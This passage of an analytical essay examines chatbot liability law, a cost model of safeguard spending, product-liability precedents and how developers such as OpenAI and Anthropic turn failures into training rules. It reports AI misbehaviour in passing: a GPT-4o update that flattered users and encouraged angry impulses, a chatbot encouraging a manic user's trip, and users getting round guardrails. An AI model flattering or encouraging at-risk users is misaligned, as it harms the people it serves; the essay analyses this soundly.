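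Florida's lawyers contrast OpenAI's advertising with its record. They cite social media posts that assure parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, a campaign that shows the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the state, such advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

A state's deception claim avoids most of the obstacles in the families' cases. Consumer protection law covers both products and services, so the state does not have to prove which one ChatGPT is. Section 230 does not protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. A state enforcing its own law has not accepted OpenAI's terms of service. The state generally has to prove that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, not that it caused a particular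 death.

The misuse defence is largely irrelevant to the claim that OpenAI misled parents about safety. If OpenAI told them something false, it was false before any child used the product. Evidence that users got round the safeguards could even help the states. OpenAI cites Adam Raine's alleged evasion to show that he was at fault, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the attorneys general cite easily circumvented guardrails as a sign that OpenAI's safety claims were hollow.

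OpenAI could also argue that reasonable people understand "safe" to mean safe in ordinary use, and that its warnings about mistakes correct any false impression. It could call a phrase about experts in your pocket puffery, a boast the law does not expect anyone to take literally. Those arguments are weaker against specific assurances to parents about teenagers.

User conduct matters more to Florida's nuisance claim, which requires the state to connect OpenAI to a continuing danger to the public. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. OpenAI would have trouble making that argument, because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT and can suspend any account.

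A developer can respond to a deception claim by changing the model or by rewriting the advertisement, which is much cheaper. The state suits may therefore put less pressure on training than their number suggests, unless a court or a settlement requires specific safeguards. Florida is seeking such a requirement by asking for an injunction and an end to the alleged nuisance. The suits still add to developers' costs for harms that a jury in a private case might have blamed entirely on users.

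The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Status | Question or case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | Can product liability claims against a chatbot app go ahead? | Yes in *Garcia*, as far as they concern the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it |
| Decided | Does free speech defeat such a case at the outset? | Not in *Garcia*; the judge left open whether a model's output is speech |
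| Decided | Must Soelberg's estate wait for the state court? | No |
| Settled | *Garcia* and several other families' suits against Character.AI and Google | Terms undisclosed |
| No known ruling | Is ChatGPT a product or a service? | In dispute in the 33 coordinated California suits |
| No known ruling | Do misuse, breach of terms or bypassed safeguards defeat or reduce an injury claim against a chatbot developer? | Pleaded in *Raine* |
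| No known ruling | Must a developer warn or report when a user may be dangerous? | Raised in the Florida State University, Tumbler Ridge and Doe suits |
| No known ruling | Did OpenAI deceive the public about safety? | Suits by ten states |
| No appellate ruling | Does Section 230 cover answers that a chatbot composes? | Not part of the motion to dismiss in *Garcia* |

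## How liability changes what makers design against

Until courts rule on the misuse defence, developers have to guess their share of liability when they plan safeguards. The earlier comparison of *srH* with *C* covered a single safeguard that a developer either builds or leaves out, but most safeguards come in degrees. A developer can write a hundred training examples or a hundred thousand, and hire two testers or fifty.

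### A model of safeguard spending

Suppose a developer can spend *x* million dollars a year on preventing one class of failure, such as dangerous instructions disguised as fiction. With no safeguards, these failures would cause *H* million dollars of harm a year. The first dollars go to the easiest fixes, so each extra dollar prevents less harm than the last. A simple way to represent this is to let the remaining harm be *H* exp(−*kx*), where exp is the exponential function and *k* measures how well the spending works. The developer pays a share *s* of the remaining harm and chooses *x* to make its total cost as small as possible:

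cost = *x* + *sH* exp(−*kx*)

Extra spending is worthwhile as long as each dollar saves more than a dollar of liability. At the cheapest point it saves exactly a dollar, which means that *ksH* exp(−*kx*) = 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = ln(*ksH*) / *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this back into *H* exp(−*kx*) leaves a remaining harm of 1/(*ks*). If *s* is 1/(*kH*) or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the developer spends nothing.

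The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, with *H* at 40 and *k* at 0.5. At that value of *k*, each million spent removes about 39 per cent of the remaining harm.

| Liability share (*s*) | Spending | Remaining harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

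A court that puts 20 per cent of the fault on users does little damage to the developer's incentive to prevent harm. The developer still adopts nearly all the safeguards worth having, so society loses almost nothing. But society loses a great deal if the developer escapes liability for nine-tenths of the harm, and a rule that puts nearly all the fault on users could remove most of the safeguards.

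Developers put little effort into failures that are hard to fix, whoever is liable for the harm. If *k* were 0.03, so that a million dollars removed only 3 per cent of the harm, a developer with a liability share of 80 per cent would spend nothing. Neglect of a failure is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that users are held liable for it. A fair test of the hypothesis has to compare failures that are about equally hard to prevent.

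### What goes into the liability share

Leaving aside legal fees and punitive damages, the liability share is the product of four numbers: the chance that a harm leads to a claim, the chance that the claim ends in a finding of defect or a settlement made in expectation of one, the fraction of damages the developer still owes after comparative fault, and the chance that the victim can collect.

Suppose half the bystanders in cases like the garage fire sue, half of those win, juries assign the developer 40 per cent of the loss, and the developer can always pay. Its share is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 10 per cent. Under the European rule that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, the 0.4 becomes 1 and the share rises to 25 per cent. The developer's best level of spending then rises from $1.4 million to $3.2 million, and the remaining harm falls from $20 million to $8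 million. Because the four numbers multiply, a rule that makes suing easier can raise the developer's share as much as one that redefines a defect.

The spending model counts only legal bills. Suppose bad publicity costs the developer another 30 cents for every dollar of harm, whoever the law blames. Failures with legal shares of 80 and 10 per cent then have effective shares of 110 and 40 per cent, and the remaining harms are $1.8 million and $5 million instead of $2.5 million and $20 million. A company that cares about its reputation should therefore show a much weaker version of the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

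If a regulator requires a safeguard, the developer's share of liability matters only if it would push the developer beyond the required minimum. Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability gives developers to improve their safeguards. If an insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, better safeguards save a developer nothing until the premium changes. An insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting the safeguards and basing the premium on them.

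### When the user cannot pay

The model accounts only for the developer's share, but users also respond to liability. Hay and Spier (2005) showed in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that if consumers can pay for the harm they do to others, it is better not to hold the manufacturer liable.

A haulage company that compensates every pedestrian its lorries hit will train its drivers and pay extra for better brakes, which lorry makers will compete to supply. If the lorry maker paid the compensation instead, the haulage company would have less reason to hire careful drivers.

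The argument fails when consumers have little money. Someone who could never pay for a house fire has no financial reason to buy a product that is less likely to cause one. When consumers are similar to one another and have limited assets, Hay and Spier recommend residual-manufacturer liability, under which the consumer pays what he can and the manufacturer covers the rest. California's rule for economic losses works a little like this, whereas Georgia's leaves the neighbour to bear part of her loss.

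Most chatbot users could not pay for a death or a house fire, so the case for making developers cover the shortfall seems strong. But this can backfire when the people most willing to pay for a product are also the most likely to do harm with it. For example, a subscription price that covers losses from fraud might drive away students while fraudsters keep paying. The case for leaving liability with solvent users depends on buyers being able to recognise a safer product, and even a large company would struggle to compare how well two chatbots resist a made-up story.

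### Testing creates evidence

A developer that tests for a misuse learns how to prevent it but also creates a record that it foresaw the misuse. Plaintiffs already rely on such records. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content. Gizmodo reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a warning by safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

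The spending model suggests that the fear of creating evidence does most damage where the law already blames the user. Suppose testing doubles *k* from 0.25 to 0.5, because the developer can aim its training at known weaknesses, but adds ten percentage points to the developer's share of liability, because the results help plaintiffs. If that share was 40 per cent before testing, testing cuts the developer's total cost from $9.5 million to $6.6 million, so it should test. If the share was 5 per cent, testing raises the total cost from $2 million to $4.2 million, which discourages the developer from testing even though testing would cut the remaining harm from $40 million to about $13 million.

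Testing too little also carries legal risk. Edelson told TIME that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months of testing" on GPT-4o, and the Carrier complaint makes a similar allegation. Slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) list failing to do adequate safety studies, despite a known increase in risk, among the grounds on which courts have awarded punitive damages. Foreseeability includes what a developer had reason to expect, so avoiding tests could help it only with dangers too obscure for anyone to blame it for missing.

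There appears to be no public evidence that an AI developer has skipped a test for this reason. Lawyers' advice on this would usually be privileged, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Fixing a product after an injury

A later improvement can look like an admission that the old design was defective, so American law limits its use as evidence. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars evidence of later precautions when a plaintiff offers it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025). Federal Rule 407 also bars such evidence as proof of a product defect (McQuillan, *Limiting Limited Liability*, 2023). A 1997 amendment extended the federal rule to strict liability (*§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*).

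The Supreme Court of California took the opposite course on strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). In 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed the aluminium gear box, which he said had cracked from metal fatigue. Three years later the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000, and the manufacturer appealed.

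The court upheld the award. It reasoned that strict liability does not depend on negligence or culpable conduct, so section 1151 did not apply. It also rejected the manufacturer's policy argument, because it thought it unrealistic that a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would leave a defect in place and invite many more lawsuits, even if a property owner might put off mending a step for fear of strengthening the case of someone who fell on it. In his dissent, Justice Clark wrote that carmakers change hundreds of parts every year to save money or attract buyers, and that jurors may wrongly take any one change as an admission of a defect.

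According to *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a Harvard Wiki teaching note on the case, neither side of this debate has data on whether the exclusionary rule changes what mass producers do. The spending model supports the *Ault* majority when the developer is liable for a large share of the harm. In the model's example, a $1.4 million fix halves yearly harm of $40 million. If the developer is liable for 80 per cent of the harm, the fix saves it $16 million in legal costs, so it would go ahead even if the change added $1 million to the cost of its pending cases. If it is liable for only 10 per cent, the fix saves $2 million, and the same added cost would cause a loss in the first year.

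Because of *Ault*, it matters more whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is, the families in the coordinated California suits can use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence for their strict liability claims. If it is a service, section 1151 bars them from using those safeguards to prove negligence. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, where Rule 407 would normally exclude evidence of later safeguards for both kinds of claim.

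These rules cover only measures taken after an injury, so plaintiffs can still cite safeguards that a developer weakened or removed before it, as Mondaq notes. The Raines do this with OpenAI's alleged refusal rule from 2022. Rule 407 also does not define which measures it covers, as McQuillan complains. Many federal courts have held that an investigation after an accident is not a remedial measure. A developer that reruns its safety tests after a death might therefore be able to keep the resulting fix from the jury, but not the test results. This gives it a reason to fix the model without studying the failure too closely.

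### Car crashes

Car accidents provide an early test of whether makers change their designs when courts start holding them responsible for predictable events. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a widow alleged that her husband died in a side-on collision because his Chevrolet's frame had no side rails. A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against her. It accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but held that they are not part of a car's intended purpose.

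Two years later, another federal appeals court disagreed. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on crash had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the driver's head. The court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit crash injuries, since crashes are a foreseeable part of driving. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and in 1977 the Chicago court abandoned *Evans*.

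Cars became much safer in the decades after *Larsen* raised carmakers' share of liability for crash injuries, but regulation and government purchasing better explain one of the improvements, steering columns that collapse in a crash. General Motors began fitting these columns to its 1967 models, before the ruling. The federal government had demanded such features in the cars it bought, Congress had passed a motor safety act in September 1966, and the first national standards took effect in January 1968. A 1981 evaluation by the federal road-safety agency estimated that the new columns cut drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes by about 12 per cent.

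The policy scholar John Graham studied several car safety features in a 1991 Brookings volume, *The Liability Maze*. He concluded that regulation, consumer demand and engineers' sense of professional responsibility would probably have produced the improvements without expanded liability, though lawsuits sometimes brought them sooner. Even this modest effect can matter, because a safeguard that arrives three years earlier can save many lives. Lawsuits can also reveal information that regulators and buyers then act on, so the causes are hard to separate even in detailed case studies.

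### Lighters

American courts disagreed about whether manufacturers had to design cigarette lighters to guard against children playing with them, even though this misuse was completely predictable. *Griggs v. BIC* (1992) arose after a small child started a fire that burned a baby. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law rejected the strict liability claim because children were not the lighter's intended users, but it let the family pursue negligence because the danger was foreseeable. Courts in Alabama and Ohio were more willing to let a jury consider whether a lighter without a child-resistant mechanism was defective.

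In July 1994 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, began requiring new disposable lighters to be too hard for at least 85 per cent of the under-fives in a test panel to operate. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith, Michael Greene and Harpal Singh, who worked for the agency, compared fires started by under-fives with fires started by older children. The under-fives' share of these fires fell from 71 to 48 per cent. The researchers estimated that the standard had cut fires by under-fives by 58 per cent and prevented about 100 deaths in 1998.

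Their comparison is useful because a decline in smoking, or the spread of smoke alarms, should have affected both age groups. It cannot separate the effect of the standard from the effect of manufacturers' fear of lawsuits over small children, since both encouraged the same mechanism. But the standard probably had the larger effect, because it covered the whole country from one date, while the courts' rulings were inconsistent.

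The lighter standard counts somewhat against the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) that general rules such as tort law usually handle new technology better than laws written for it. Dickinson mainly worries that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules. That objection is stronger for chatbots, which change every few months and which people misuse in thousands of ways, than for lighters, which were a mature product with one well-understood misuse and a simple test.

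### Guns

The gun industry has very little liability for criminal misuse. In the late 1990s, about 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers over the costs of shootings. To end many of the suits, Smith & Wesson agreed in March 2000 to supply locks with its guns and to work on pistols that only an authorised user could fire. Gun owners boycotted the company, and the next year its British parent sold Smith & Wesson for a fraction of what it had paid. Reputation does not always push a company towards safety, and an AI developer whose customers resent refusals faces similar but milder pressure from them.

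In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It still allows claims for design defects when someone uses a gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the statute treats that act as the sole cause of the harm. With an ordinary product, a California jury would have to decide whether the act was the sole cause.

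In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old boy in Illinois took the magazine out of his father's pistol, thought the pistol was empty, and killed his friend with the round left in the chamber. The friend's family argued that Beretta, the pistol's maker, should have fitted a device that stops the gun from firing without its magazine. The state's supreme court held that the statute barred the claim because the boy's act was a criminal offence, even though he had not meant to hurt anyone.

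The spending model predicts that gun makers would spend little on preventing such accidents. The Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot make them spend more, because Congress has barred it from regulating guns. In 1991 the US General Accounting Office estimated that a childproof safety and an indicator showing whether a gun is loaded could together have prevented 31 per cent of accidental shooting deaths. Federal law still requires neither, though the 2005 statute did require dealers to supply a lock or other storage device with each handgun, which costs much less than redesigning the gun. California made loaded-chamber indicators and magazine devices compulsory on many new pistol models.

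It is harder to show that immunity caused deaths. Accidental gun deaths in the United States fell from about 790 in 2005 to about 460 in 2018, according to official mortality statistics. Deaths were already falling before the statute, and changes in gun storage, hunting and emergency care may explain much of the trend. The industry's record fits the model's prediction about design better than any prediction about deaths.

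### Tesla and the inattentive driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* resembles a chatbot case more closely, because it concerns software that its maker could update and a user who ignored instructions. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

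The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). It valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

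In *Benavides*, Tesla owed about $243 million, or 188 per cent of the victims' losses, although the jury mostly blamed the driver. Without punitive damages, it would have owed 33 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle the case for $60 million before the trial, and that it had settled many similar cases or had them dismissed. Tesla also won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023. If one claim in 20 ended like *Benavides* and the others cost nothing, Tesla's average liability would be about 9 per cent of victims' losses. Rare punitive awards can restore some of the incentive that comparative fault removes, but they are hard to plan for.

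Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida limited what jurors could hear about Tesla's later improvements. In December 2023, the company had recalled Autopilot through a software update that gave drivers more frequent alerts. Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* admitted the recall only to show that such changes were feasible, and it barred other later changes as proof of Tesla's culpability. But the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages by showing that Tesla had known of a defect from similar crashes and failed to act. Under that approach, a company takes less legal risk by fixing a known problem than by leaving it alone.

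Bloom also let the jury see Tesla's advertising and Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot, because they could affect what an ordinary buyer expected. One video described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). Advertising like this makes it easier to foresee that drivers will not pay attention.

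In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief argues that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, and that the three missing features were not standard in the industry. It also warns that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, and that this would have made its cars less safe.

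That warning is reasonable where courts respond to a safety feature by demanding more of them. It fits Autopilot less well, because the plaintiffs complained that the system and its advertising encouraged drivers to look away. The missing features were also more ordinary than the brief implies. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose driver-assistance system had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, although neither feature would necessarily have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator.

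Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, and Alabama and Georgia joined his brief, Electrek reported. He argued that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. About five weeks earlier, his office had sued OpenAI. If the court accepted his fallback request and limited punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the company would still owe about $170 million, or 132 per cent of the losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no later ruling has surfaced.

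The timing of Tesla's safety changes gives the hypothesis only weak support. In 2017, federal crash investigators asked carmakers to monitor drivers better, and the plaintiffs said Tesla was the only one that never replied. Tesla started using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in some models in May 2021, a month after the Benavides family sued, but it was also under pressure from regulators and reviewers. The 2023 recall followed a two-year federal investigation and came well before the verdict. In December 2025, four months after the jury punished Tesla over an inattentive driver, Musk wrote that a new version of its more advanced Full Self-Driving software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, which looks like relaxing a safeguard against inattention.

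### Liability and innovation

The Chamber's broader claim is that heavy liability discourages companies from developing new products. Economists have tested this, with mixed results. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending and new products. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. Companies seem to respond to moderate legal risks by developing products that reduce them, but to give up on products when the risks are extreme.

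In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when American states capped the damages patients could win from doctors, patents for medical devices fell by about 14 per cent as a result. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and inventors respond to that demand. By the same logic, making hospitals or employers liable for harm from the chatbots they use could lead to safer models even if the developer were never sued.

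Their *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) found the opposite effect after a wave of lawsuits over jaw implants. The implant maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a tiny amount of Teflon for each implant. DuPont usually won, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants because those sales earned too little to justify the legal risk. Implant patents then fell by about 36 per cent compared with those for other devices. A company that gives away an AI model for others to build on could likewise decide that medical or mental-health uses aren't worth the legal risk.

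Inventors can also respond to a danger without a change in the law. Galasso and Luo found that patents for technology that reduces radiation doses rose after news reports in 2009 that hospital scanners had given patients too much radiation. They attribute the rise to buyers' greater awareness of the risk. The spending model leaves out this reputation effect, which could explain some AI safeguards that appeared soon after both a scandal and a lawsuit.

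Patents measure invention, not safety. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied accidents directly, using a 1994 American law that ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Because these aircraft were already built, the study could not show how the law affected new designs. A chatbot developer can redesign its product at any time, and a 15-year-old in distress is much less likely than an aircraft owner to adjust his behaviour to the rules on compensation.

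## How a failure becomes a training target inside a laboratory

Before a developer redesigns anything, someone in the company has to decide that an answer was a failure, and what kind. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for two nights tells a chatbot that he feels incredible and close to universal truths. He asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow because he needs to see the Northern Lights. The chatbot encourages him and lists some flights. He goes, ends up in hospital, and his sister complains to the developer.

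The conversation comes from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The Model Spec includes the cheerful reply as an example of what not to do. The hospital and the sister are invented, because no developer appears to have published the full path of a real complaint. But OpenAI and Anthropic have described enough of the steps to trace most of the path the sister's complaint would take.

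### Sorting the complaint

Public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products regularly lead to changes in the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI has not said who first reads a complaint like the sister's, or whether a letter from a lawyer goes to different people.

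Someone then has to classify the failure. OpenAI's scheme has three classes of risk. Under "misaligned goals", a model pursues the wrong objective, for example by deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up their desktop. Under "execution errors", it understands the task but gets something wrong, such as the dose of a medicine. Under "harmful instructions", it causes harm by doing as it was told.

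The flight search falls under harmful instructions because the chatbot understood the request and the flights were real. Requests for help with a violent attack belong to the same class. By default, OpenAI's model obeys instructions in this class unless they fall into a specific category that calls for a refusal or a safer answer. This leaves the man unprotected, since the model was supposed to find the flight until someone wrote a category that covered him.

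The first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) drew a line close to the legal one between defect and misuse. It says that a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, even though a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI called the thief's use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to the usage policies, which allow the company to act against his account. That label would not settle the matter in court, because OpenAI had plainly foreseen the misuse. A court would probably still side with OpenAI under the risk-benefit test, since shopkeepers need the answer and thieves mostly know it already.

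OpenAI has also given a more practical reason for leaving some misuse to other safeguards. Its *Model Spec* (version of 12 February 2025) explains that spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards. An email asking for payment looks the same whether an accountant or a fraudster sends it. This reason would hold even if developers had to pay for every fraud, so the law is not necessarily why a developer classifies a failure as misuse.

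### Writing the rule

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says its legal department weighs in, along with research, engineering, product, safety, policy and communications. It has not published who can veto a rule or what its lawyers advised about any of the rules. Outsiders sometimes contribute too, as when the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules for users under 18, which OpenAI added in December 2025.

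One of the three goals at the start of both 2025 versions is to protect the company's licence to operate from "legal and reputational harm". Legal risk therefore influences the rules as a matter of stated policy. But the phrase covers both law and reputation, so it doesn't show which of them mattered for any particular rule.

In one case, the terms of service directly shape the model's intended behaviour. A user may ask the model to translate a pasted passage or correct its grammar, even though somebody else may own the copyright. OpenAI says the model should assume the user has the necessary rights because its terms forbid users from violating other people's rights. This largely fits the hypothesis, since a contractual promise determines what the model should do. The stakes are low, though, and OpenAI also points out that translating text the user already has adds little risk.

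OpenAI gives each rule for its models a level of authority. Users and business customers can change the defaults but cannot override a root rule. OpenAI uses the root level mostly for behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically injure people, break the law or undermine the system of authority. In October 2025 it extended its root rule on self-harm to delusions and mania. If an excited man who has slept very little plans to travel, for example, the model should now acknowledge his excitement, mention his lack of sleep, and encourage him to talk to a professional or someone he trusts before he goes.

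A written rule helps people tell, in OpenAI's words, "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug. Such a bug resembles a manufacturing defect because the product departs from its maker's plan, except that every copy of the model shares it. If the model follows a bad rule, the plan is at fault, and a plaintiff would plead design defect.

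Anthropic relies less on specific rules. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for its model Claude to read, and it treats the document as the final authority: all its other guidance and training should be consistent with it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute bans, including one on helping with biological weapons. A model trained this way might hesitate over the flight to Iceland even if nobody at the company had thought about mania.

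Anthropic's constitution sets a stricter standard for what Claude does unprompted than for what it does on instruction, and for harm it does directly than for harm that someone else freely chooses to do with its help. To illustrate this second distinction, Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught lockpicking to a future burglar. The distinction is close to the legal idea of a superseding cause, but Anthropic presents it as ordinary morality, and most people would have agreed with it before any lawsuits about chatbots.

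### Examples, graders and training

OpenAI originally intended the Model Spec as a guide for the researchers and data labellers who produce training examples. For the new rule on mania, they might write a few hundred conversations with sleepless, elated users, each with a good answer and a bad one. Azar reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data (examples written by a model) and to rank answers.

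Developers sometimes train against a failure before publishing a rule about it. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of distress more accurately. It added a section on delusions and mania to its Model Spec more than three weeks later. OpenAI describes much of its spec-writing as translating existing internal work into simpler language, so its staff were probably working from an unpublished rule. Anyone using the dates of public rules to test the hypothesis should allow for this delay.

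A poor choice of grader produced OpenAI's best-known case of flattery. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and the updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI scored that model's answers for flattery in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal in training. Nobody had broken the usage policy, so OpenAI had to change how the model behaved with everybody rather than refuse requests or ban users.

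OpenAI has usually approached misuse by training the model to take account of the person asking. Under its October 2025 rules, someone who says he is building a spherical bomb gets no help calculating its volume, while someone who only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb gets the formula. Refusing prevents very little, since the formula is in school textbooks, but OpenAI's reason is that helping a person who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. A user can get past a rule like this by not stating his purpose.

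With GPT-5, OpenAI moved towards what it calls safe completions, which are graded on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user seems to mean harm. The system card cites dual-use questions as the reason, since honest and dishonest users can ask them in the same words. This brings training against misuse closer to design defect law, where a jury would also ask whether a safer answer was feasible.

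Neither company publishes how many training examples each failure gets, or how heavily each grader is weighted relative to the others. Whoever sets those numbers decides how much the sister's complaint matters compared with, for example, faster answers to coding questions. A lawyer could strongly influence that decision without the public rules showing it.

### Tests, filters and bans

Before release, someone has to check that the training worked. With its March 2026 post, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It had no such test for flattery in April 2025. In the post that Willison quoted, the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because its other tests and user trials looked good. It promised to treat such behaviour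 problems as a reason to block future launches. That was more than three months before the Raines sued, which suggests that public embarrassment can be enough to prompt such a promise.

After release, the two kinds of failure lead to different safeguards. OpenAI built a router that moves conversations with users in acute distress to a model better able to handle them. To counter misuse, it can block particular requests, watch for unusual activity and close accounts. It is unclear from the public documents who makes the final decision in either case, though the plaintiff in the Doe suit alleges that a member of the safety staff could reverse an automatic ban. The legal label has its most obvious use at this stage, because the developer's right to close an account comes from the terms of service.

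Closing the account would not help the man who wanted to fly to Iceland, and monitoring designed to catch offenders can be just as unhelpful to a suicidal user. Fortune (2025), covering the lawsuit, reported that Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI could have suspended a fraudster who set off as many flags as Adam's messages allegedly did. But suspending a boy in crisis might cut off a source of help, so detecting a suicidal user needs a different response, such as alerting a parent or a trained person. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the family sued.

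### The user who fits neither route

A process built around mistakes and attackers can miss the sincere user who comes to harm. The chatbot made no factual error that an accuracy test would catch, and the user did nothing that a jailbreak test would imitate. The model could pass both kinds of test and still encourage people like him.

Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are concerned with much more capable future systems, but the same tension exists on a small scale. A model trained to follow instructions more faithfully will delete fewer files by accident, but it will also be better at helping a user in a manic episode book a flight.

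OpenAI has since filled some of the gap. The October 2025 version covers indirect signs of danger, such as a user who has lost his job, cannot pay his rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the risk even though he has not mentioned suicide. Another new root-level section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI strengthened its guidance on teenage users in December 2025 and clarified it again in August 2026.

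This sequence does not fit the hypothesis well. A sincere user has the strongest legal claim because the developer cannot easily accuse him of misuse, so a company guided by its share of liability should have written a rule for his case early. OpenAI banned help with shoplifting by May 2024 but did not publish a rule on mania until seventeen months later. One explanation is that its staff thought in terms of bad requests and wrong answers, and his case fit neither category. Another is that almost nobody had sued over this kind of injury before late 2024, so the expected cost looked close to zero whatever the law might turn out to be.

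### How researchers divide the risks

Researchers make a similar division, mainly in order to match each risk with a remedy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is about severe harms from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It sorts them into four groups:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
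- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without recognising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and systems interact, with no single one at fault.

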